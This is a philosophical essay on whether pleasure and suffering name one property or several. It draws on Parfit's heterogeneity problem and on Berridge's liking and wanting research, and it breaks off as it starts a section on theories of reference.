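# What "pleasure" and "suffering" should refer to if valence is several properties

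## Hedonism, valence, and two ways pleasure might not be one thing

In moral philosophy, "hedonism" usually means the claim that all and only pleasures are intrinsically good, and all and only sufferings are intrinsically bad. That is how the word is used here. It can also mean the claim that only pleasure and pain ever move people to act. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, asserted both claims in the opening sentences of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, but they are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* classes the claim about motives as empirical psychology, and it could be false even if the claim about value were true.

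Something is intrinsically good if it is good apart from anything it leads to. The pain of a dog bite may usefully teach a child to avoid strange dogs, but a hedonist still counts the pain itself as bad. Hedonists hold that all pleasures are intrinsically good, including some that most people would rather exclude. Massin's *On pleasures* opens with a list that ranges from hot baths and chess to torturing a cat and humiliating an enemy. A hedonist has to count the torturer's pleasure as intrinsically good, and can object only to the cat's suffering and the cruelty's other effects. Hedonists also hold that only pleasure is intrinsically good, so they value friendship, knowledge and achievement only for the pleasure they bring.

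"Pleasure" has a very broad meaning here. In *Methods of Ethics* (1907), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick used it for refined intellectual and emotional gratifications as much as for the coarser enjoyments of the senses. "Suffering" is equally broad and includes grief, nausea and boredom as well as toothache. Philosophers often call all of this "pain", which can mislead. Words like "pleasure" and "suffering", which a theory of value uses to say what is good or bad, are value terms.

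### What hedonists take for granted about pleasure

Hedonists have usually assumed three things about what "pleasure" refers to. The first, unity, is that all pleasures share one property that nothing else has. The second, value-making, is that this property makes those experiences good, so "because it is pleasant" fully explains why an experience is worth having. The third, comparability, is that pleasure comes in amounts, so one can ask which of two experiences, or two lives, contains more.

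Even if all and only pleasures are good, it doesn't follow that pleasure and goodness are the same thing, or that pleasure is what makes things good. Almost all and only animals with hearts have kidneys, but hearts and kidneys are different organs, and having one isn't what makes an animal have the other. "Pleasure" might likewise cover a mixed group of states that all happen to be good. But a main argument for hedonism needs more than that. According to this argument, if you ask why each thing you think good is good, the answer always comes back to pleasure, and no further explanation is needed. If "pleasure" is only a label for a mixed group of states, we can still ask why each of those states is good.

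Comparability is the most demanding of the three. Encyclopedia.com's *Hedonism* includes it in the definition: one state of affairs is more desirable in itself than another if and only if it contains more pleasant states of mind, in some sense of "more". Bentham took "more" to mean greater intensity and duration. He listed seven measures, but as Ole Martin Moen (2012) observes in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the other five concern a pleasure's causes, effects and distribution. Sidgwick reasoned that this commits a hedonist to a further claim: if one pleasure is more intense than another in a definite ratio, the weaker one must equal the stronger in amount if it lasts long enough. So an experience of intensity *h* that lasts for a time *d* has the value *h* × *d*, with *h* negative for suffering, and the value of a life is the sum of these products. For example,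 ten minutes at intensity 6 equal half an hour at intensity 2.

That sum makes sense only if the scale has a true zero, which Sidgwick called the hedonistic zero: a perfectly neutral feeling. If the zero is set one unit too low, every neutral minute counts as +1, and enough of them outweigh any joy. Sidgwick admitted that the scale has little support. People cannot feel two pleasures at full strength side by side, so they mostly compare them in imagination, and the belief that each has a definite degree remains, in his words, "incapable of positive empirical verification". John Stuart Mill rejected the single scale. He held that some pleasures are higher in quality, as judged by people who have tried both kinds, and that no quantity of intensity and duration captures the difference.

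### Valence and natural kinds

Psychologists use the more neutral word "valence" for the positive or negative character of a feeling or reaction. In *How to Unify Theories of Sensory Pleasure*, Murat Aydede (2014) writes that the smell of freshly baked ciabatta and his son's laughter have positive valence for him, while the taste of spoiled milk and the scrape of fingernails on a chalkboard have negative valence. Among emotions, relief has positive valence and dread has negative valence. Because the word applies to reactions as well as feelings, we can ask whether a creature could have a positive reaction without feeling anything, a question that would sound odd about "pleasure".

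Calling pleasure positive and pain negative does not guarantee that they belong on a single scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pleasure*, intuition can't rule out that they rest on different neural systems and that neither is merely the absence of the other. A hedonist could accept this, but would then need to explain how much pleasure cancels a given amount of pain.

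Whether "pleasure" or "valence" picks out a single thing in nature is a question about natural kinds, which are categories whose members share a nature that supports reliable generalisation. Gold is the stock example. All gold has the same atomic structure, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one sample knows the melting point of the rest. Weeds, by contrast, are just plants the gardener does not want, so if one weed is poisonous, that is no reason to expect the next one to be.

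In *From the Heterogeneity Problem to a Natural-Kind Approach to Pleasure*, Antonin Broi asks whether pleasure is a natural kind. He starts from the properties that usually occur together when someone enjoys something. The experience is conscious and feels a certain way, the person wants it to continue and appraises it favourably, the appraisal shapes later behaviour, and the experience seems worth having. Water also has a cluster of familiar properties, such as being transparent and drinkable, and the discovery that it is H₂O explained why they go together. For kinds that lack a strict essence, such as biological species, some philosophers require only an underlying causal mechanism that keeps the properties together. Pleasure would be a natural kind if either an essence or a mechanism held its properties together, and a mechanism in the brain is the most likely candidate. Broi thinks there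 is a fair chance of this, partly because people agree so well about which experiences are pleasant. But he does not treat it as settled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005) describes the existence of such a kind as "open to refutation by new science".

### The heterogeneity problem

Philosophers had doubts about the unity of pleasure from introspection long before brain science raised any. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates remarks that the fool takes pleasure in his foolish hopes and the wise man in his wisdom, and that only a fool would call these pleasures alike. Derek Parfit gave the list that people now cite. It includes the pleasures of quenching a fierce thirst, sex, music, working out a hard problem, reading a tragedy, and the knowledge that your child is happy. He could find no distinctive quality common to them. Sidgwick had looked for one earlier and reported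 that pleasant feelings shared only a relation to desire, the one expressed by the word "desirable". The difficulty of finding a feeling common to all pleasures is called the heterogeneity problem. It also arises for suffering, since grief for a friend does not feel like a bee sting, though fewer philosophers have pursued it there.

The argument against a shared feeling has two premises. The first is that if one feeling made all pleasures pleasures, people who attended carefully would find it in each of them. The second is that people who attend carefully do not find it. Neither premise is secure. Philosophers disagree about the second. Moen thinks that ice cream, being loved and a good detective story do share something, "perhaps a certain kind of positive buzz", while others insist that they do not. Against the first, Broi points to the flavour of a strawberry, which combines taste and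 smell. Nobody can separate the two by attending to the flavour, and people who gradually lose their sense of smell tend to complain first that food has lost its taste. Jolly Cheong (2026) similarly argues that the problem gets most of its force from a requirement that the pleasant quality be isolatable, and that philosophers should drop the requirement. Trying to inspect a pleasure may even disrupt the feeling, because it is a demanding task, and some brain activity that perhaps represents one's current mood falls during demanding tasks.

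So Parfit's list leaves open whether pleasures have something in common, but it means that anyone who thinks they do must say what it is. The replies fall into two groups.

Felt-quality theorists hold that an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Some, such as the early G. E. Moore, believe that all pleasures share one distinctive feeling, however different they are otherwise. Ben Bramble, a recent defender of this view, argues that nobody can pick out the feeling because it comes in tiny, almost imperceptible amounts scattered through the experience. That would explain why introspection fails to find it, but it also means that introspection cannot test the theory, and Broi reasonably objects that the theory has no independent support.

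More felt-quality theorists now favour a hedonic tone, which Shelly Kagan explains by comparison with loudness. A symphony, falling rain and a bird's chirp have no sound in common, but all three have a volume, and anyone can rank them by it. Loudness is a dimension of each sound rather than an additional sound, and pleasantness would be a dimension of experience in the same way. Moen develops this into the view that pleasure and suffering are opposite ends of one dimension along which experiences vary. This avoids some awkward consequences of treating pleasure as a separate feeling that sensations set off, with each person having a single overall level of enjoyment. Someone who eats chocolate while pinching a finger has a mild pleasure and a mild pain at once, in different places, and a single level could not capture both. Moen's view can account for both because each experience has its own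 tone.

Attitudinal theorists hold that an experience is a pleasure because the person having it wants it, likes it, or takes some other favourable attitude to it. In Chris Heathwood's version, which is the most exact, a sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given time if and only if the person who has it desires at that time, intrinsically and *de re*, that it be occurring. "*De re*" means that the desire is about that very sensation. "Intrinsically" means that the person desires it for its own sake, which excludes cases like that of Aydede's strawberry farmer, who is sick of strawberries but glad of the taste because it means that his crop is ready to sell. Fred Feldman appeals instead to a distinct attitude, being pleased that something is so, which he says need not have any feel.

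This approach can accommodate Parfit's list, since satisfying a thirst and reading a tragedy can both be pleasures without feeling alike. It also has a simple explanation of why pleasure and suffering are opposites: people want one to continue and the other to stop. But Heathwood has to say that pancakes taste pleasant because you want the taste, rather than that you want them because they taste pleasant. "I want it because it is pleasant" then reduces to "I want it because I want it". Philosophers call this the Euthyphro problem, after the Plato dialogue in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Moods are also hard for this approach to explain, since euphoria does not seem to be directed at anything. Eden Lin's *Attitudinal and Phenomenological Theories of Pleasure* (2020) tries to reconcile the two families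 of theories by proposing that the attitudes that make experiences pleasures themselves feel a certain way.

Massin instead defines a pleasure as a mental episode that is good, for its own sake, for the person who has it. This makes pleasure a single kind of thing again, but it also makes the goodness of pleasure true by definition, so hedonists can no longer present it as a discovery about something they identified in some other way.

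### Splitting by variety and splitting by component

These replies all concern one way pleasure might not be a single thing, which is that different pleasures might share no single felt quality. We can call this variety splitting. If Parfit is right, the pleasures of listening to music and quenching a thirst share no such quality.

Component splitting is the discovery that one pleasure normally involves several properties that can occur apart. When a thirsty walker takes a first mouthful of cold water, liking is the hedonic reaction to the water, and wanting is the motivational pull towards the next mouthful. An evaluative component represents the water as good, which will bring the walker back to the same tap tomorrow. There may also be a constructed component, a felt pleasantness that depends on the walker interpreting bodily feelings through learned concepts such as "refreshing". These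 components ordinarily occur together, so people have little reason to distinguish them. But affective neuroscientists, who study the brain processes behind feelings, have evidence that they can separate. In addiction, for instance, people can go on wanting a drug that they no longer like.

Variety splitting and component splitting are independent. If liking, wanting, evaluation and constructed feeling never occurred apart in any creature, but the whole bundle felt one way with music and another with water, there would be variety splitting without component splitting. Even if Moen is right that a single hedonic tone runs through every pleasure on Parfit's list, we still have to ask which component the tone accompanies when someone wants a thing without liking it, or likes it without wanting more.

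Even if the symphony and the chirp in Kagan's analogy both have a loudness, "loudness" could mean the pressure of the sound waves at the ear or how loud the sound seems to the listener. A dog whistle can produce plenty of pressure at a person's ear and still seem silent to them. Knowing that all sounds share the dimension of loudness doesn't help us choose between these two meanings.

The separation of wanting from liking is an even bigger problem for attitudinal theorists. Moen remarks that the response that unifies unlike pleasures can be described as wanting, liking or desiring, and that any of these will do. He is right, and the choice hardly matters for Parfit's list. It matters a great deal when wanting and liking occur separately, because Heathwood's desires and Feldman's attitude of being pleased may then sort the same experiences differently, though the "wanting" that neuroscientists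 measure may not be the desire Heathwood has in mind. Broi suspects that much of the intuitive support for desire theories may come from cases in which the wanting was conspicuous but the pleasure came from the liking.

The discoveries also threaten different parts of hedonism. Variety splitting threatens unity and, as a result, comparability. If the pleasures of music and water share no quality, nobody can compare them by how much of it each contains. An attitudinal theorist can restore both by measuring the strength of the attitude. But this puts value-making in doubt, since an experience that is pleasant only because somebody wants it seems to owe its goodness to the wanting. Broi (2026) later develops this objection in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure* and argues that it does not depend on accepting an attitudinal theory.

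Component splitting threatens unity because several properties may each be present in every ordinary pleasure, and each has some claim to the name. This causes the most trouble for value-making. The best reason for thinking pleasure good is that it seems obviously so; few serious thinkers, as Roger Crisp has put it, have argued that innocent pleasure is worthless. But people formed that conviction on cases like the cold water, where all the components were present together, so it doesn't tell them which components are good. Component splitting also creates a new problem for comparability. Suppose a heavy smoker's twentieth cigarette of the day scores 2 for liking and 8 for wanting, and a ripe peach scores 7 and 3. Even if each scale is sound, there is no fact about which contains more pleasure until somebody specifies what the word refers to.

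There are four possible answers for both "pleasure" and "suffering". A hedonist can say that "pleasure" refers to only one component, most likely liking. Or several components might count as pleasure, each good in its own right, much as the philosopher Labukt already counts several felt qualities. Pleasure might instead be a weighted sum of the components. Or, according to error theory, "pleasure" refers to nothing, and claims about the value of pleasure are untrue.

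## How liking, wanting, evaluation and constructed feeling come apart

All four answers assume that the components can occur separately. There is good evidence that liking and wanting do, though most of it comes from rats. It is harder to show this for evaluation and constructed feeling, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether these are additional components or rival theories of what liking is.

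### Liking and wanting in rats

A rat can't report that it enjoys sugar, so researchers infer liking from its face. A drop of sugar water makes a rat lick its lips, and a bitter drop makes it gape and shake its head. Human babies react similarly. Experimenters usually run the liquid into the rat's mouth through a thin tube, film its face and count the reactions in slow-motion playback. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so the count shouldn't depend on how much it wants the liquid. To measure wanting, they record how much an animal eats, how hard it works for food, or how quickly it approaches a cue that predicts food.

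A rat still licks its lips at sugar after surgeons have disconnected its forebrain, so the reaction alone can't show that the rat feels anything. But it is more than a reflex to sweetness. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge describes how the same thing becomes more or less rewarding as the state of the body changes. Food is more rewarding to a hungry animal, and even seawater tastes pleasant to one that lacks sodium. The rat's facial reaction changes too, so a rat short of sodium licks its lips at salt water that would normally make it gape. It therefore seems fair to call this a hedonic reaction, and to leave open whether the rat feels anything.

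Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, concluded that dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, makes animals want rewards but has little to do with liking them. Many scientists had thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. Berridge and Robinson gave rats a toxin that kills dopamine neurons, which removed up to 99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and neostriatum, two forebrain regions that respond to rewards. The rats stopped eating, and the experimenters had to feed them by tube. Yet they licked their lips at sugar and gaped at bitterness as normal rats do, and they could still learn to dislike a taste that came before illness. Berridge and Robinson call wanting "incentive salience", meaning whatever makes a reward, or a cue for the reward, attract an animal's attention and draw the animal towards it.

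Raising dopamine increases wanting but again leaves liking unchanged. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual in the gaps between their brain cells. The mutants ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice, with fewer pauses and distractions, but they made no more liking reactions when they tasted sugar.

Researchers can also change an animal's facial reactions to food without changing how much it wants the food, so the earlier results don't just show that facial reactions are hard to change. Peter Carruthers reviews this work in an unpublished paper, *Liking versus Wanting*. Stimulating one small area of the ventral striatum makes an animal smack its lips more at food without making it eat more, and suppressing the area reduces these reactions without reducing how much it eats. Stimulating a neighbouring area makes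 the animal eat more vigorously and work harder for food without changing its facial reactions. Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, describe the wanting systems as large and robust and the liking systems as small and fragile, which may be why scientists took so long to find the liking systems.

Berridge's laboratory gave rats a mouthful of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever slid into their cage. Rats hate this, and they learned to find the lever repulsive. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They had no chance to learn that salt had become pleasant, so a memory of enjoyment can't explain why they wanted the lever.

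The experiment separates wanting from learned value, not from liking. According to *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, an appetite for sodium should increase liking for salt as well as wanting, so the rats would probably have enjoyed the salt if they had got any. Suppose the lever's learned value is −5. If the body's needs could only multiply learned values by a positive number, a multiplier of 2 would give −10, and no multiplier could make the lever attractive. Something must therefore recompute the lever's pull from the state of the body, without new experience.

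*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports recordings of dopamine neurons in rats drinking salty water. Normally the rats licked less and the neurons' activity fell below its resting level. After sodium depletion the rats licked vigorously, and the neurons responded even more strongly than they had to sugar. So dopamine activity followed how welcome the taste was at that moment, as one would expect of a liking signal. This doesn't undermine the 1998 result, because a signal can follow liking without producing it, and the rats in that study kept their liking reactions with almost no dopamine. But researchers can't conclude from a burst of dopamine alone that they have found wanting rather than liking.

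### Liking and wanting in people

Researchers can't ethically destroy 99% of a volunteer's dopamine, so the human evidence is more indirect. In the 1970s and 1980s, doctors gave a few patients a button that sent electrical pulses to sites near the striatum. The patients pressed it almost continually, sometimes ignoring everything else, and people announced the discovery of the brain's "pleasure centre". Berridge and his colleague Morten Kringelbach later reviewed the reports. They noted that the patients had shown little sign of enjoyment and hadn't reported pleasure, and concluded that they had mostly felt an urge to press the button again. This fits the rat results well, but it reinterprets a handful of cases and relies on what the patients didn't mention.

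The standard example of wanting without liking is addicts who crave a drug they no longer like. In the late stages of some addictions, they don't even expect to enjoy it. Carruthers adds a milder example from his own life. He plays solitaire as a break from writing, decides this round is the last, and then finds himself starting another, bored and not expecting to enjoy even winning.

Carruthers thinks that wanting is a goal, which the brain's reward systems can set directly without the person seeing anything good in it. Habit is a poor explanation, because interrupting a habit doesn't usually cause distress, and an addict who can't inject will readily snort the drug instead. An emotional urge, like the urge to run from a bear, is a better candidate, but addicts can make long and elaborate plans. Carruthers contrasts wanting with longing, which English speakers also call wanting. When you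 long for something it seems good to you, which puts longing closer to liking. This distinction matters for attitudinal theories of pleasure such as Heathwood's. If the desires in his theory are longings, the rat experiments don't count against it, because they aren't about longing. If they are any state that moves people to act, an addict who injects without pleasure is a problem for the theory.

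The human evidence is mixed. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues gave 27 people levodopa (which raises dopamine), risperidone (which blocks some dopamine receptors) and a placebo, each on a different day. The participants rated their pleasure while listening to music and showed how much they would pay for songs. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both their reported pleasure and the amount they would pay, and risperidone decreased both. If dopamine affects only wanting, the pleasure ratings shouldn't have changed.

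One possible explanation is that the ratings include wanting as well as liking, since much of the enjoyment of music comes from waiting for the next phrase. That would preserve Berridge's distinction, but it would also mean that people's reports of pleasure don't measure liking alone. Another is that liking for music depends on dopamine even though liking for sugar doesn't, which would mean that liking has more than one mechanism. Either explanation makes it harder to measure pleasure by asking people about it.

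Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, looked for reactions that people don't report at all. They flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for participants to notice, each masked by a neutral face shown for longer. Thirsty participants shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown angry faces, and in a second experiment they were willing to pay more for it. The two groups did not differ in how they said they felt.

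Two years earlier, Berridge and Winkielman (2003), in *What is an unconscious emotion*, had argued that evidence like this supports "unconscious liking", a positive reaction that the person is entirely unaware of. The experiment can't support that conclusion, because researchers elsewhere use pouring, drinking and paying to measure wanting, and the experiment had no measure of liking comparable to a rat licking its lips. The flashed faces may have made the drink more attractive without making anyone like anything. It's also possible that participants had a faint feeling that the mood questionnaire was too crude to detect. The study does show that something positive or negative can influence people's choices without appearing in their reports.

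### Is valence a representation of value?

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) argues that valence is only the evaluative component, the representation of something as good or bad. On this account, an emotion such as fear begins with an appraisal, usually fast and automatic, of something that matters to the organism. The appraisal simultaneously speeds up the heart, prepares an action such as running or freezing, and produces valence. The urge to run comes directly from the appraisal, not through valence. Carruthers uses this to explain Berridge's results, treating wanting without liking as an action tendency that occurs without valence.

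Valence does its work elsewhere. When you decide between two restaurants, you imagine each meal, react to each, and usually pick the one with the better reaction. Valence also attracts attention, which is how a half-noticed memory of a Caribbean holiday can interrupt someone's proofreading. And it drives learning. If *V* is the value you have stored for apples and *v* is the valence you get from actually eating one, then the new stored value is

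*V* + α(*v* − *V*),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast you learn. Someone who expects a 6 and gets an 8, with α at 0.5, will expect a 7 next time.

Carruthers argues that a signal with these roles must represent adaptive value, meaning how far something helps or harms an organism's survival and reproduction. Valence guides choice and learning because it carries information about this value, and according to the leading theories of mental representation, that is what it takes for a signal to represent something. The organism doesn't need a concept of goodness. Carruthers compares valence to the sense of number, which lets many animals perceive that one group is larger than another although they have no concept of number. On this view, when someone enjoys an apple, the apple is normally what seems good to them, not the experience of eating it. A hedonist who accepts the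 view has to say that the only thing with intrinsic value is a representation that something else has value.

The main rival is imperativism, on which pleasant states are more like commands than descriptions. A command such as "Close the door!" can be obeyed or ignored, but it can't be true or false. The philosopher Manolo Martínez thinks the pleasure of eating an apple has a content like "Get more of this apple!" Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward think the command concerns the experience itself. In *Valence*, Barlassina writes that a pleasant experience has the content "More of me!" and an unpleasant one "Less of me!"

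Evaluativists such as Carruthers think that valence represents value. Barlassina's best case against them is a hot pepper. You bite into it, your mouth burns, and you run to the fridge for milk, although you know that the pepper hasn't damaged your mouth. If the unpleasantness were just a representation of damage, knowing that it was false should have stopped you. An evaluativist can reply that visual illusions also persist when we know better, but people don't usually act on an illusion once they have recognized it. Carruthers's best case against the rival view, that unpleasantness has the content "less of this", is a gruesome accident. On that view people should look away, but they stare. This is what you'd expect if valence represents badness, because bad things are worth knowing about.

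Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, offer a more general argument. A mental state sits between the world, which affects the senses, and behaviour. If it carries more information about the world, they hold, it is a description, and if it carries more information about what the person will do next, it is a command. If it carries as much about one as about the other, it is both. They also hold that states nearer the behavioural end of the process are more likely to be commands. "Information" has its technical sense here. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is

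*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once you know *Y*. The unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Martínez and Barlassina's main example is a 1976 study by George Mower of how pleasant different temperatures feel to people. A cool object is pleasant to someone who has overheated and unpleasant to someone who is chilled, and the reverse is true of a warm object. So from the pleasantness alone you can learn a lot about whether the person will seek more of the object or avoid it, but almost nothing about the temperature of the object or of the body. They conclude that the pleasantness is a command.

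A simplified version of the argument shows where it is weak. Suppose your body is equally likely to be too hot or too cold, and a bath is equally likely to be warm or cool, whatever the state of your body. You find the bath pleasant if it corrects your temperature and unpleasant if it makes things worse, and you stay in if it's pleasant and get out if it isn't. Knowing that the bath is pleasant gives 0 bits about whether the water is warm, 0 bits about whether your body is hot, and 1 bit about whether you will stay, which supports imperativism. But it also gives 1 bit about whether the water suits your body, and Carruthers can say that this is what pleasantness represents. By Martínez and Barlassina's own rule, this tie would make valence both a description and a command.

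Martínez and Barlassina foresee this reply. They object that the property in question, "cold body and warm object, or hot body and cool object", is artificial, and that minds don't represent lists of unrelated alternatives. But the alternatives are related, because in both of them the object brings the body closer to its normal temperature. That is a single property, and it matters a great deal to a warm-blooded animal. Martínez and Barlassina themselves rely on a model of learning in which valence depends on whether an action moves an agent closer to its goals or further away. Besides, people don't always do what their feelings favour. An exhausted marathon runner can feel awful and keep running, so in real life valence gives less than full information about behaviour.

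They can still appeal to their other principle, since valence arises late, after the brain has combined information about the world with information about the body. But they describe both principles as fallible guides, and this one doesn't seem strong enough to support the argument alone. Carruthers adds that commands should show up in the brain areas that plan actions or maintain goals, while valence shows up mainly in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, and in deeper structures such as the ventral striatum. Martínez and Barlassina answer that "get more of this" is advice and not a plan, so there's no reason to look for it in the planning areas. The dispute looks unresolved and may be partly verbal, because Carruthers accepts that valence affects action and his opponents accept that it depends on what is good for the organism.

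More important for the question of splitting, neither side treats evaluation as something that accompanies liking. For Carruthers, liking something just is representing it as good in this primitive way, so his evaluative component and Berridge's liking may be the same thing described in two ways. Stored value, however, can separate from liking. The salt-starved rats had stored a bad value for the lever and pursued it anyway. Similarly, someone who eats a chicken salad and wakes up vomiting may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks, even if she knows that a virus was to blame and would tell anyone that chicken is perfectly good food. Her learned reaction and her considered judgement are conflicting evaluations.

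### Core affect and constructed feeling

Some psychologists think that people construct their emotions from simpler feelings. In 2003 James Russell proposed that at every waking moment a person has a simple feeling, which he called core affect, that varies from unpleasant to pleasant and from sluggish to activated. You can be in a pleasant, sluggish state on a sofa or an unpleasant, activated one in a traffic jam. Core affect needn't be about anything. It becomes fear or delight when you attribute it to something, appraise that thing and act. Russell therefore treats pleasantness, but not fear, as basic.

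Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, gives learned concepts a larger role. She argues that the brain constantly predicts and interprets signals from the body, using concepts that people pick up from their culture. A churning stomach can become dread before an exam, longing on a railway platform, or just hunger. She denies that the brain has a dedicated circuit for each emotion. Her view isn't quite that pleasure itself is a cultural construction, though people sometimes read it that way. Her 2006 paper is titled "Valence is a basic building block of emotional life", and in her later work affect, which varies in pleasantness and arousal, still underlies every emotion.

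So neither theory, on its own, shows that pleasantness has a constructed component. That requires evidence that concepts change how pleasant something feels, and there is plenty. Hilke Plassmann and colleagues found that people rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it was expensive. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that people liked an ambiguous smell better when it was labelled "cheddar cheese" than when it was labelled "body odour". Similarly, people who expect a placebo to reduce their pain tend to feel less of it.

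These findings are compatible with two views. Concepts might partly make up the pleasantness, so that a creature without concepts could not feel it. Or they might be one more cause of it, as adding sugar is. Carruthers takes the second view. He thinks that a quick appraisal produces valence first, and that beliefs and expectations then strengthen or weaken it. Rats and newborn babies also react to sugar, which shows that the liking reaction doesn't need concepts. But a defender of the first view can deny that this reaction is the feeling, and we can't tell from the wine experiment which view is right.

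Interpretation also has limits, and it probably alters existing feelings more than it creates them from nothing. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected students with adrenaline and put each in a room with an actor who behaved either euphorically or angrily. Students who didn't know why their hearts were racing tended to catch the actor's mood more than those who did, and many psychologists concluded that arousal is neutral until somebody interprets it. But the uninformed students differed only weakly from students given a placebo. When Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo, and separately Christina Maslach, ran similar experiments in 1979, unexplained arousal tended to feel bad even in cheerful company.

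### Does valence split?

Carruthers, the main defender of the view that valence is one thing, argued in *Valence and Value* (2018) that scientists already know enough about its causes and effects to count it as a single natural kind. Barlassina disagrees with him about what valence is but agrees that it is a single kind, and summarises the case in three parts. First, one brain network responds to rewards as different as sex and money, whether people see, touch or imagine them. Second, the same treatments affect different kinds of bad feeling, so that paracetamol eases the pain of social rejection as well as physical pain. Third, people choose between very different pleasures, such as a meal and a book, which is easier to explain if both are pleasant in the same way.

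The paracetamol argument is the weakest of the three. Aspirin relieves both fever and headache, but that doesn't make them the same condition. The other two arguments are better, but they support the view that people use a single measure to make choices, which may or may not be the pleasantness they feel.

An abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, builds on this gap. It argues that "valence" covers two natural kinds. One is the valenced character of experiences, such as the niceness of a taste, which depends partly on the sense involved. The other is value, an abstract "common currency" that the brain uses to compare otherwise unlike options. The abstract cites evidence that patches of the smell-sensing tissue in the nose respond differently to pleasant and unpleasant odours, and that the brain's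 responses to pleasant and unpleasant pictures depend heavily on the kind of picture. People also find it hard to ignore how pleasant something is when they judge its colour, which suggests that they don't process the two separately. The brain regions that seem to respond to valence regardless of the sense are largely the ones that respond to value in studies of decision-making.

The most important study on its list is by Junichi Chikazoe and colleagues, from 2014. The abstract correctly cites it as evidence that most brain responses linked to pleasant and unpleasant tastes differ from those linked to pleasant and unpleasant sights, but that is only half of what the study found. Chikazoe's team scanned people while they looked at pictures and tasted liquids, and compared the patterns of brain activity with how pleasant the participants said each one was. Some regions had a pattern for pleasantness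 that was specific to sight or taste, but the orbitofrontal cortex had one that was common to both and even carried over from one person to another. Carruthers could cite this shared pattern in support of his own view.

The two sides agree on most of the data but disagree about whether the shared pattern in the orbitofrontal cortex represents pleasantness or decision value. Pictures and tastes can't settle this, because people would normally choose the things they rate as more pleasant. A better test is a case where pleasantness and decision value differ, such as a foul-tasting medicine that a patient would pay a lot for. If the shared pattern followed the price, that would favour the abstract's proposal, and if it followed the taste, that would favour Carruthers. If the proposal is right, the "amount of pleasure" people seem to consult when they choose may not be an amount of pleasure.

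Even Carruthers doesn't think valence is unified in every respect. He writes that largely separate networks handle positive and negative valence, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale, although people can compare them and trade them off. He also thinks valence can be unconscious, because it can attach to a memory or perception before the person becomes aware of it. If so, valence may be a single kind of which felt pleasure is only a part.

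The evidence for separating these components is strongest in rats, where wanting and the facial liking reaction can each go up or down without the other. I would be surprised if anyone overturned that, but we can't tell from the rat experiments whether the reaction comes with any feeling. In people, there is good evidence that expectations change how pleasant things feel. There is decent but less direct evidence that people can crave what they don't enjoy, and the study of hidden faces suggests that reactions can influence choices without reaching awareness. The music experiment suggests that human ratings of pleasure don't correspond neatly to the liking reaction in rats. The claims that evaluation differs from liking, and that concepts partly make up felt pleasantness, are interpretations that some reasonable people reject. None of these experiments measured all four components in the same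 individual at the same time.

### Four test cases

An addict spends the day scheming to get a drug, expects no pleasure from it and gets none. He wants the drug intensely but doesn't like it. It seems good to him only in that taking it will end the urge. Relief might count as a pleasure, so suppose he gets no relief either and starts craving again.

Enjoyment can occur without pursuit. Dopamine-depleted rats lick their lips at sugar but would starve with food in front of them. Barlassina also cites rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, which still show the facial signs of liking salt but accept only very weak salt solutions. He combines two separate studies to get this result, so the depleted rats are the safer example. The closest human case may be depression. Michael Treadway and David Zald point out that depressed people often rate sweet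 tastes as highly as other people do, but are less willing to work for rewards.

A reaction can steer choice without being reported. A thirsty person drinks more and offers more money for a drink because of a smile she never noticed, yet says she feels no different. The smile increased her wanting, and perhaps the value she placed on the drink. We can only guess whether she liked it more, but for this test case we assume that she did and that she felt nothing.

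The same arousal can be felt as thrill or dread, depending on how a person interprets it. Suppose two people jump out of a plane with the same pounding heart and rush of adrenaline. One is sure that her parachute works and is exhilarated, while the other has just begun to doubt his and is terrified. Carruthers, who gives this example, explains the difference by saying that beliefs adjust valence. A constructionist would say that the two jumpers made different feelings out of the same bodily state. On either account, nobody could tell from their heart rates which of them was enjoying the jump.

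## What a word refers to when the thing it named turns out to be several

A thirsty walker calls her first mouthful of cold water a pleasure. If liking and felt pleasantness can occur apart, it isn't obvious whether she is talking about one, the other or both. Philosophers call the relation between a word and the thing it is about "reference". They have mostly studied it using names of people and words from physics and chemistry, and their theories differ on what "pleasure" refers to.

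### Reference by best fit

*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard version of descriptive theories of reference. Competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word refers to whatever uniquely or best satisfies that description. If nothing comes close to satisfying it, the word refers to nothing.

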